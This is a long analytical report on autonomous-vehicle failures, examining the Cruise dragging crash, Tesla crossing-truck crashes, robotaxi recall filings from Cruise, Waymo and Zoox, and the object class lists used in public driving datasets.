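Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have stopped in time if the software had issued a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in the lane. Koopman takes this as proof that stopping was physically possible. Exponent stresses that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Both points are correct, but stopping in time would have required a response with no delay, which is a demanding standard even for a computer.

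The software had a better chance to avoid running her over earlier, when the Nissan hit her. Judging by the recorded speeds, the robotaxi was then about 23 metres from where it would later run her over. Exponent calculated that it needed less than 7 metres to stop from about the same speed. Software that recognised the collision in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had about two seconds to act. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. A perfect label from the moment she landed would have gained much less time, so the inability to represent a collision between two other road users probably mattered more than the lost label.

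### How the type of collision chose the response

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a separate part of the car's software, the Collision Detection Subsystem, which detects a collision and selects the car's response. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

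This subsystem has its own short lists of categories. According to Exponent, it sorts whatever the car has hit into two groups, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for vulnerable road users and other small objects. Anything unclassified goes into the second group. It also places the impact at the front, rear, left side or right side.

The two-way division of objects worked as its designers intended. Exponent concluded that losing the pedestrian label had no effect on the car's behaviour after the collision, because the subsystem treats every non-vehicle as it would a pedestrian. But the subsystem misidentified the location of the impact, which it worked out from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The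 track therefore put her beside the car, and the subsystem recorded a side impact.

The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian. The side impact counted as less severe and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road and parks. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Within 0.1 seconds of coming to rest, the car drove forward with the woman under it.

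Several of the car's sensors registered signs of the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman suggests that its developers had not trained it on images of legs protruding from under the car, but the published evidence does not confirm this. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated as her body resisted the car's movement.

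The car stopped because its software mistook the effect of her leg under a rear wheel for a mechanical fault. The leg made that wheel turn out of step with the others, and a diagnostic interpreted this as a failed wheel speed sensor, according to a passage of the law firm's report quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024). This error limited the harm by ending a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

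If the subsystem had chosen the correct category, it would have recorded a frontal impact and the car would have stayed put. In that respect, the dragging began with an ordinary perception error. But even when the subsystem correctly identifies a side impact, pulling over can be as dangerous as it was here, because a cyclist hit from the side can fall under the car's rear wheels. The four locations don't include "underneath", and the published account describes no state for a trapped person.

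Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman similarly proposes that after any collision that might have involved a person, the car should wait for remote staff to look at the scene. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, by which time the car was already moving. Waiting requires no new object category, but it leaves cars standing in traffic. Koopman thinks Cruise may have chosen the quick pullover because the public and the city had criticised its robotaxis for blocking roads.

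### The recall and Cruise's explanation

Cruise filed recall 23E-086 on 2 November 2023, covering all 950 of its driverless systems. The filing describes a defect broader than the 2 October crash: the car might pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path, which would include someone who had tripped. Cruise states that with its software update the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. The filing does not specify whether the engineers improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, added a category or changed the response to a side impact. These changes would protect against different accidents, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the broader problem the update solved.

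The wording also shows why recall filings need checking against other evidence. According to the filing, the robotaxi "braked aggressively but still made contact", but by Exponent's figures, nearly all of that braking happened after the impact.

Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In an earlier discussion, according to the law firm's account quoted by The Autopian, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and the cars kept running. The exact sequence was unusual, but Koopman argues it is foreseeable that cars will throw pedestrians into other lanes. Cruise's own recall covers any person lying low in front of the car.

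In a blog post about the investigations, Cruise attributes the pullover to the side-impact classification and calls the map error a contributing factor. It describes the first contact with the woman as unavoidable, a stronger claim than Exponent's "may not have been avoidable".

### Two Teslas and two crossing trucks

Earlier crashes of cars with driver assistance show a simpler gap, in which the designers had left a situation out on purpose. Tesla's Autopilot steers within the lane and controls speed, but it is not an ADS because the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

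On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway. The car passed under the semitrailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. It was daytime, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The NTSB found no sign in the car's records that the system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

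The car's collision avoidance system was designed to recognise slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead of it in the same lane. As a fallback, the cruise control could brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar also detected it. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

Other manufacturers had set the same limit. Every company that NHTSA asked about automatic emergency braking said that its systems up to the 2016 model year were not designed to brake for crossing vehicles. NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided a crash in most rear-end scenarios, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it. NHTSA found no defect in the design of Tesla's system, which had worked as its makers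 specified.

Tesla and its supplier Mobileye explained the crash differently. In a statement published by Electrek, Mobileye's Dan Galves defined automatic emergency braking as "rear-end collision avoidance" and promised detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018. By this account, the system had no category for the situation. eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash* reports that Tesla officials said Autopilot had difficulty distinguishing the truck's white side from an overhead sign, which would mean that it confused two things it might in principle have told apart. The evidence cannot establish which explanation is right, because the images that investigators recovered from the car did not show the crash and the recorded data contained no sign of any detection.

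On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under another crossing semitrailer, this time in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver also died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the car was travelling at 69 mph and the truck was crossing at about 11 mph. Autopilot had been on for 9.9 seconds.

Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the warning and braking systems to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. It also said the system might classify a vehicle as a threat late, or not at all, if the vehicle's shape was complex or unusual. The system would brake only if a camera detection matched the radar data, but the camera software did not consistently detect and track the truck, and none of its detections matched. Because warnings were limited to same-lane traffic and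 recognition was also unreliable, fixing only one of these problems might not have saved the driver.

A strictly enforced ODD could have protected against both. Tesla's manual described Autopilot as intended for limited-access highways without cross traffic, where a system that cannot recognise crossing trucks should rarely encounter one. But the software let drivers use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, including the one in Delray Beach, where 34 roads and driveways joined a five-mile stretch. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had not formally responded by the time the second report appeared. In another investigation, Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it.

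The NTSB blamed the Delray Beach crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and on the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on Autopilot. It listed unrestricted use of the system as a contributing cause. As in Tempe, the designers relied on a human to respond to what the software could not recognise.

### Why some systems ignore stationary objects

The overhead sign Tesla mentioned illustrates a problem that has influenced the design of many radar-based systems. Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap to it is closing. For a car travelling at 69 mph (30.8 metres per second), the gap to every stationary object straight ahead closes at that same speed, whether the object is a sign above the road, a metal plate in its surface or a broken-down truck. Older automotive radars measured height poorly, so a sign that the car would pass beneath could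 look much like an obstacle in its lane. Braking for all of these objects would cause constant false alarms, the problem that had led Uber to delay its system's braking.

Radar can easily separate a moving car ahead from the background because its speed relative to the radar differs from that of stationary objects. Some designers therefore programmed the software to discard radar returns from stationary objects, or to ignore them unless a camera confirmed the obstacle. This filter works well for following traffic, the original purpose of adaptive cruise control. But it makes "stationary" a category of objects assumed to be harmless, which is wrong for a car that has stopped in the lane.

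A crossing truck can fall into the same category even though it is moving, because radar registers only movement toward or away from the sensor. The Delray Beach truck was moving at about 4.9 metres per second, but almost entirely sideways. For a part of the trailer five degrees off the car's line of travel, the truck's motion would have changed the closing speed by only 0.4 metres per second (4.9 × sin 5°). A radar that sorts objects by closing speed would therefore have registered it as almost stationary. Neither Florida report establishes that Tesla's software discarded such a return, so the filter is only a possible part of the explanation.

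Requiring the camera and radar to agree has a similar drawback. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm at 1% of harmless places, with independent errors. If the car brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall from 1% to 0.01%, but missed obstacles rise from 5% to almost 10%. If the camera recognises an oddly shaped truck only half the time, the pair will miss more than half of such trucks. These figures are invented, but requiring agreement generally reduces false alarms at the expense of missing more obstacles. The trade-off is worst for objects that look least like the training examples.

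Cars using Autopilot have also hit stationary obstacles. One struck a stopped fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Two months later, another hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that absorbs the energy of an impact, in Mountain View. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) is the NTSB's report on the second crash. The collision avoidance system in the Williston car was supposed to recognise stopped vehicles in its lane, which would include a fire truck. Because an attenuator is not a vehicle, that car would have had to rely on its fallback for unclassified objects. A stationary-object filter could remove either obstacle from the radar data, so adding a class for fire trucks would not by itself make a car brake for them.

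### Comparing the gaps

In the two Florida crashes, the missing category was a relation, that of a truck crossing the car's path. A system can have a good class for trucks and still have no response to one that crosses in front of it. Cruise's software likewise had labels for two other road users but no category for the relation between them. Tesla and Mobileye knew about their gap and could describe it in advance, whereas Cruise employees called their case "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" in the days after the crash.

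Cruise's collision categories were too broad as well as wrongly applied. "Side impact" covered both a light brush against the door and a person partly under the car. The wheel diagnostic also didn't distinguish a broken sensor from a trapped leg, but this happened to help because the response to both was to stop. A broad category is acceptable when the response to it is safe for every case it covers. Cruise's rule that every non-vehicle might be a person meets this condition, but its rule that a car may move after a side impact does not.

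The systems also lost information as it passed between their parts. Cruise's software had had information for half a minute that a pedestrian was nearby, but the part that chose the response after the collision relied on a faulty last position and did not check where she had gone. Uber's software discarded a person's past movements when it changed her label, and Cruise's in effect discarded the person when it lost track of her. Koopman recommends that software account for people it has recently stopped tracking, and that it locate everyone nearby, including anyone under the car, before the car moves. In the Teslas, if only one sensor detected an object, that information never reached the brakes.

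### What crash reports leave out

These investigations all began with a crash, so they cannot show how often such gaps occur. Cruise estimated one recurrence every 10 million to 100 million miles, but the estimate spans a tenfold range, applies to only one defect and depends on the company's own simulations.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise after the company had ceased operations, gives a rare count of less serious events. Cruise identified 1,113 reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five ended in a collision, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The categories may have failed in some of the 1,108 conflicts that ended without a collision, because a pedestrian may have jumped back or the car may have braked for an unnamed obstacle after losing the label. NHTSA's summary does not give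 the labels, so it cannot be used to calculate how often a wrong category was harmless.

Successes are even harder to count, because ordinary driving seldom leaves a public record. But the Williston report records that on the driver's last trip, a 41-minute drive, the Tesla's cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times before it failed to detect the truck.

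## What robotaxi recall filings say about categories

Robotaxi companies also file recalls over events that no crash investigator would examine, including some in which their cars hit nothing. Between 2022 and November 2026, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox filed at least 16 recalls with NHTSA. On the standard form, companies report the number of vehicles affected, the defect, its cause, the sequence of events and the remedy. They rarely take cars off the road for repair, because they own the cars and have often installed corrected software before filing. The vehicle count usually covers every driverless car that ran the faulty software, not just those that did something wrong, so it reflects the size of the fleet.

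### Wrong forecasts: a bending bus and a backwards pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and its rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. Cruise found that its software had predicted the rear section's motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

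Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, a blog post about the collision, reports that the software had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted the rear section's path from the front section's path instead of from the rear section's own movement.

This is the clearest false assumption in any of the filings, and it involved an unusually detailed category. Software that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle would have had to rely on that section's measured movement, and would probably have braked sooner. The rule that a rear section follows its front is correct, but the software wrongly gave its forecast for the hidden front section more weight than its measurement of the visible rear. Uber's software seems to have made a similar mistake in Tempe.

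The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January and corrected it two days after the collision. Its cars had driven over a million miles without a human driver, with no other collision of this kind.

An earlier Cruise recall, covering 80 vehicles, also involved an assumption about where another driver was going. Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022) reports that in June 2022, a Cruise car turning left across oncoming traffic collided with a Toyota Prius going 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Because the Prius was in the right-turn lane, the software predicted that it would turn right and stopped the robotaxi partway through its own turn to leave room. Cruise considered the prediction reasonable, but the software relied too heavily on the lane, which is usually a good guide to a driver's plans.

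On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a central turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo states that its software may have wrongly predicted the movement of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the truck.

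Waymo does not say how its software labelled the pickup or what path it predicted. The software may have treated the pickup as a trailer, which normally follows the vehicle pulling it, or as an ordinary vehicle, which normally travels in the direction it faces. In either case the category would have carried a false assumption, although a tracking error could also have produced a bad forecast. The second collision illustrates a risk particular to fleets, because both Waymo cars ran the same software, whereas two human drivers might judge an odd load differently. Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare" without giving a rate, and updated the fleet between 20 December and 12 January.

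### A pole, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision: the pole stood within the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface; it lay in the car's intended path; there was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided; and the perception software had given it a low "damage score".

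Waymo does not define the score. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, which would let a car drive over a leaf but not a brick. If so, the software detected the pole but rated it nearly harmless. That would be an ontology gap if the score came from a category that included both flimsy and solid upright objects. If the software scored each object separately, the low score was an ordinary perception error. Waymo's remedy does not show which error occurred, because it changed both the software's response to poles and the map. A road edge on the map could keep a car away from a pole whatever the pole's score.

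Waymo's cars had also been hitting chains and gates. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven collisions, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection, without specifying which.

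That leaves almost every explanation open. A thin chain might return too few laser pulses to be detected, or the software might detect the chain but not treat it as closing the road. Waymo describes the remedy only as a software update that "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. Waymo had identified chains and gates as an area for improvement before NHTSA began to investigate, so this was a known weakness that took time to fix.

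### How a rule about buses sent cars past school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, extended, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, but then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side, according to NHTSA. The agency opened an investigation in October.

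NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the most detailed explanation of a conflict between rules in any of Waymo's filings. Waymo's software had a feature that kept the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. The software also made the car stop for a school bus with its signals on. Both rules had been in place for some time without causing the behaviour that led to the recall.

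On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo does not explain why the new method gave this result. The software may have predicted that the stopped bus was about to set off, in which case a car waiting near its front corner would be in the way. That would fit the Atlanta incident, but Waymo has not confirmed that this caused it.

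The software evidently had a category for school buses, and the cars had begun to stop for them. "Priority vehicle" was too broad, though, because it grouped school buses with city buses. The assumption that a car should get out of a priority vehicle's way suits a city bus trying to pull out, but a school bus's signals require other drivers to stay where they are. A prediction error seems to have triggered the behaviour, but the car would have had no right to pass an extended stop arm even if it had correctly predicted that the bus was about to leave.

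The remedy supports this reading. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The company did not report adding a class or going back to the old prediction method. It installed the change between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, in December. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

A fault like this is hard to find by testing modules one at a time. The rule about priority vehicles seemed harmless until another module began sending it different predictions, and those predictions might have looked better for each kind of road user considered separately.

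### Violations after the remedy

When Waymo announced the recall, it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

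On 12 January 2026, about two months after the software fix, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

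This case counts against a simple category explanation. The software could represent the fact that mattered but could not determine with confidence whether it applied. It kept the car still while it sent the question to a person, who answered incorrectly. A better class list would not have helped, although a more confident classifier might have made the question unnecessary.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and that most of the school bus violations the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential and has not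 yet found that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Without knowing what caused the later violations, we can't tell whether the priority rule survived in some form. The January case suggests that at least some of them had a different cause. If so, the recall accurately described one cause of the wrong behaviour but left others in place.

### Water that the software detected

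On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit reached floodwater too deep to drive through. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and kept driving at reduced speed. The report describes a single event, and the recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

A missing category cannot explain this failure. The software had a category for the hazard, applied it correctly and passed the information on in time for the car to slow down, but the planner chose the wrong response. The same category may have covered everything from a large puddle to a river across the road, with slowing down as a compromise between them. But nothing in the filing supports that, so by the test of whether the planner lacked a fact it needed, this was a planning failure.

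As its first remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off certain faster roads when flooding was likely. This restriction works only if someone can forecast where the water will be. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a permanent remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes and the California ban

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's information about closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

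In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes its recall of 3,871 vehicles to wrongly putting the avoidance of other freeway hazards first "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and the wording allows for either or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". That may fit the first explanation, since merging traffic is a hazard, but one passenger's impression is weak evidence.

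Closed lanes are difficult for software built around objects, because a closure is a state of the road and cones only signal it. Software that treats every cone as a separate obstacle can represent each one perfectly and still steer between two of them into the closed lane. The Bay Area events look like this, but Waymo's software had some way of recognising construction zones, so it may equally have failed to recognise the zones in those events.

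The June remedy improved recognition of these zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, a sensible response to an uncertain classification. All affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

The cars then entered closed lanes again, in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 10 November, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

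Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains the manoeuvre, which Californians call a traffic break. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. The weaving is an instruction to stay behind the car. Software could correctly label the car as a police vehicle with its lights on and still miss that instruction. No published document gives the software's labels in this incident, so this too is an inference.

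California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November it had no permanent fix, and the cars were still staying off freeways.

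### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that this recall also appears to cover the whole fleet. Waymo had finished installing a fix on 6 November.

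The car followed the officer's directions at first, so the software could tell an officer directing traffic from an ordinary pedestrian. It seems to have lacked a way to keep following an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight. A human driver told to wait keeps waiting when a truck passes in front of the officer. This interpretation fits the published description well, but Waymo has not said publicly whether its software dropped the instruction, misread a later signal or did something else.

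### Filings by Zoox

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has been more willing to name a cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, it states that at speeds over 40 mph its vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car that creeps out of a driveway and eventually stops. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025) puts the number of vehicles at 270. The prediction was too certain, and a finer set of categories would not fix that. A forecast that allowed for the car either stopping or continuing might have given the Zoox vehicle a reason to slow down.

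A month later Zoox recalled its software because a vehicle that was stationary or barely moving might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. The failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) resembles the Cruise dragging case in that the software had detected the person and then lost them. Zoox argues that the danger is limited to very low speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff.

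On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* records that firefighters placed cones around the scene only after the vehicle had backed away. The software may have depended on cones to recognise a closed road, or the smoke may have blocked the sensors.

Zoox has also recalled software for the opposite fault. The software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard. In April 2024, according to Zoox, a motorcycle ran into the back of one of its test vehicles, which had braked unnecessarily for a cyclist beside it. NHTSA counted four collisions that Zoox vehicles had contributed to. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three resulted in injuries. A system that treats everything near it as a likely collision can therefore injure people too.

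Evidence from other operators could change these findings. Tesla and Avride also run robotaxis in the United States, and NHTSA's recall system doesn't cover cars that operate only in Chinese cities.

### Comparing the recalls

The table sorts the nine main cases by kind of gap: a missing category, an overly broad category, a false assumption or lost information. The third column gives the company's account, and the last column gives an inference from that account.

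| Recall | Vehicles and events | Company's account | Likely kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus (23E-029) | 300; 1 collision | Software assumed the rear section was following a hidden, moving front | False assumption |
| Towed pickup (24E-013) | 444; 2 collisions | Software wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's movement | Probably a false assumption |
| Utility pole (24E-049) | 672; 1 collision | Low damage score and no road edge on the map | Unclear; perhaps too broad a category |
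| Chains and gates (25E-034) | 1,212; 16 collisions | Fault in detection or response | Cannot be determined |
| School buses (25E084) | 3,067; 12 citations | Car moved so as not to impede a priority vehicle | Category too broad, with a false assumption |
| Flooded lane (26E026) | 3,791; 1 event | Car detected the water but did not stop | None; planning failure |
| Construction zones (26E035) | 3,871; 13 events | Wrong priority and/or failure to recognise the zone | Unclear; perhaps a missing state of the road |
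| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488; 11 events | Car entered a closed lane and kept driving | Unclear; perhaps a missing state of the road |
| Manual traffic control | 4,488; 1 collision | View of the officer was temporarily blocked | Probably lost information |

Only two of the nine cases, the articulated bus and the school buses, are well-supported examples of ontology gaps, because in both the company itself described the assumption that failed. The towed pickup and the hidden officer are plausible examples. The flood is a clear counterexample, and the other four are ambiguous.

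No company reported in any of the nine filings that its class list lacked a name for an object. The software could represent articulated buses, school buses, flood water and construction zones in some way. The problem was more often what it assumed about an object or which rule it applied first. This may partly reflect what companies choose to write, since "wrong priority" sounds easier to fix than "no such category". But it agrees with the evidence from Tempe, where the class list already had a suitable label.

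### Waymo's crash record

Waymo argues that these events should be judged against how rarely its cars crash. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). For serious crashes, Rivers gives the company's figure as 95% fewer. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the differences are large, and nothing in the recalls contradicts them.

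Crash statistics can miss faults that recall filings describe, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record even if one of its rules endangers children in a particular situation. Waymo reports no injuries in its 19 collisions with the towed pickup, the pole, and chains and gates, so none of them would appear in a count of injury crashes. Driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane wouldn't appear in any crash count unless the car hit something.

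The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of low risk when there are so few events. If each of the 12 cited school bus violations had carried a 22% risk of a collision, the chance of no collisions would still have been about 5% (0.78¹²). The real risk was probably far lower, since the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians, but 12 events are too few to establish that.

Rates per mile can mislead as well. NHTSA put Waymo's driving in October 2025 at about two million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks when it received the 12 citations, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. But most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so a more useful figure is the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove on. The same measure should be used for human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.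 Five of them seem to have done so in Austin that January morning.

Waymo's cars entered closed roads or lanes at least 24 times between 11 April and 9 November 2026, although they were off the freeways for part of that time. Waymo has attributed these events to "unusual circumstances", and the exact combination of cones, merging traffic and signs may have differed each time, but roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving. The events also continued after Waymo tried to fix the problem by changing its procedures in the spring and its software in June. This suggests a general weakness in how the system represents or ranks closures, more than a series of unrelated events.

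### What the filings leave out

The form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank or entered "NR", for "not reported", in all six of its filings from the towed pickup to the construction zones, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* has the same entry for Cruise's recall involving a bus. The companies reveal causes only in their descriptions of the defect, and some descriptions don't mention any. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox states that its vehicles "crossed the lane line unnecessarily" near intersections, which almost any software fault could cause.

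NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a useful list of what an outsider would need to assess how Waymo's cars handle school buses. NHTSA asks how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and when remote staff may tell a car to proceed. It also requests video of each incident, shown alongside the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users. To calculate a failure rate, an outsider would also need the number of times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requests too. The recall filing that Waymo submitted a week later contains none of this information.

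The filings also cover only some failures, because a company has to notice a pattern, or a regulator has to point one out, before anyone writes a report. Waymo found the first known school bus event through its own monitoring, but NHTSA began its investigation because of a news video. Cruise filed over the 2022 left-turn collision only after NHTSA suggested it. A gap in a system's categories that leads to hesitant driving or an unfilmed near miss may never produce a filing.

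## What public class lists include and leave out

Public driving datasets come with complete lists of their object categories, or classes, whereas recall filings describe what a car did without listing the categories its software can use. These datasets are collections of sensor recordings in which people have marked and named the objects, and researchers use them to train perception models. A dataset's makers usually also run a benchmark, a standard test that scores models on recordings held back from training. The benchmark often scores fewer classes than the labelers annotated, so many datasets have two class lists.

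KITTI, released in 2012, was the first large driving dataset to combine several kinds of sensor with three-dimensional boxes around objects, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). nuScenes followed in 2019 with recordings from Boston and Singapore. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presented a dataset from the self-driving company Argo AI and compared its class list with those of the other three.

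Some datasets label every image pixel or lidar point instead of drawing boxes around objects. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) does this for street images, and *SemanticKITTI* (2019) adds point labels to KITTI's recordings. *BikeScenes* (2025) is a lidar dataset made for bicycles.

| Dataset | What labelers mark | Classes annotated | Classes scored |
|---|---|---|---|
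| KITTI | boxes | 3 | 3 |
| Cityscapes | pixels | 30 | 19 |
| SemanticKITTI | lidar points | 28 | 19 |
| nuScenes | boxes | 23 | 10 |
| nuScenes, lidar version | lidar points | 32 | 16 |
| Waymo Open Dataset | boxes | 4 | 4 |
| Argoverse 2 | boxes | 30 | 26 |
| BikeScenes | lidar points | 29 | 19 |

Wilson and colleagues count only KITTI's three main classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. KITTI's label files also use a few other names, such as "Van" and "Tram".

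### A person walking a bicycle

Most public datasets would label Elaine Herzberg, the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, as a pedestrian, but they differ about the bicycle.

Waymo's rules for boxes leave a bicycle unlabeled when someone is walking it. The pedestrian rules, reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), exclude a pushed bike from the pedestrian's box. The cyclist rules, reproduced in *CorrMem* (2026), exclude a person walking with a bicycle from the cyclist class and leave riderless bicycles unlabeled. Once the person is in the riding position, a single "cyclist" box covers both person and bicycle.

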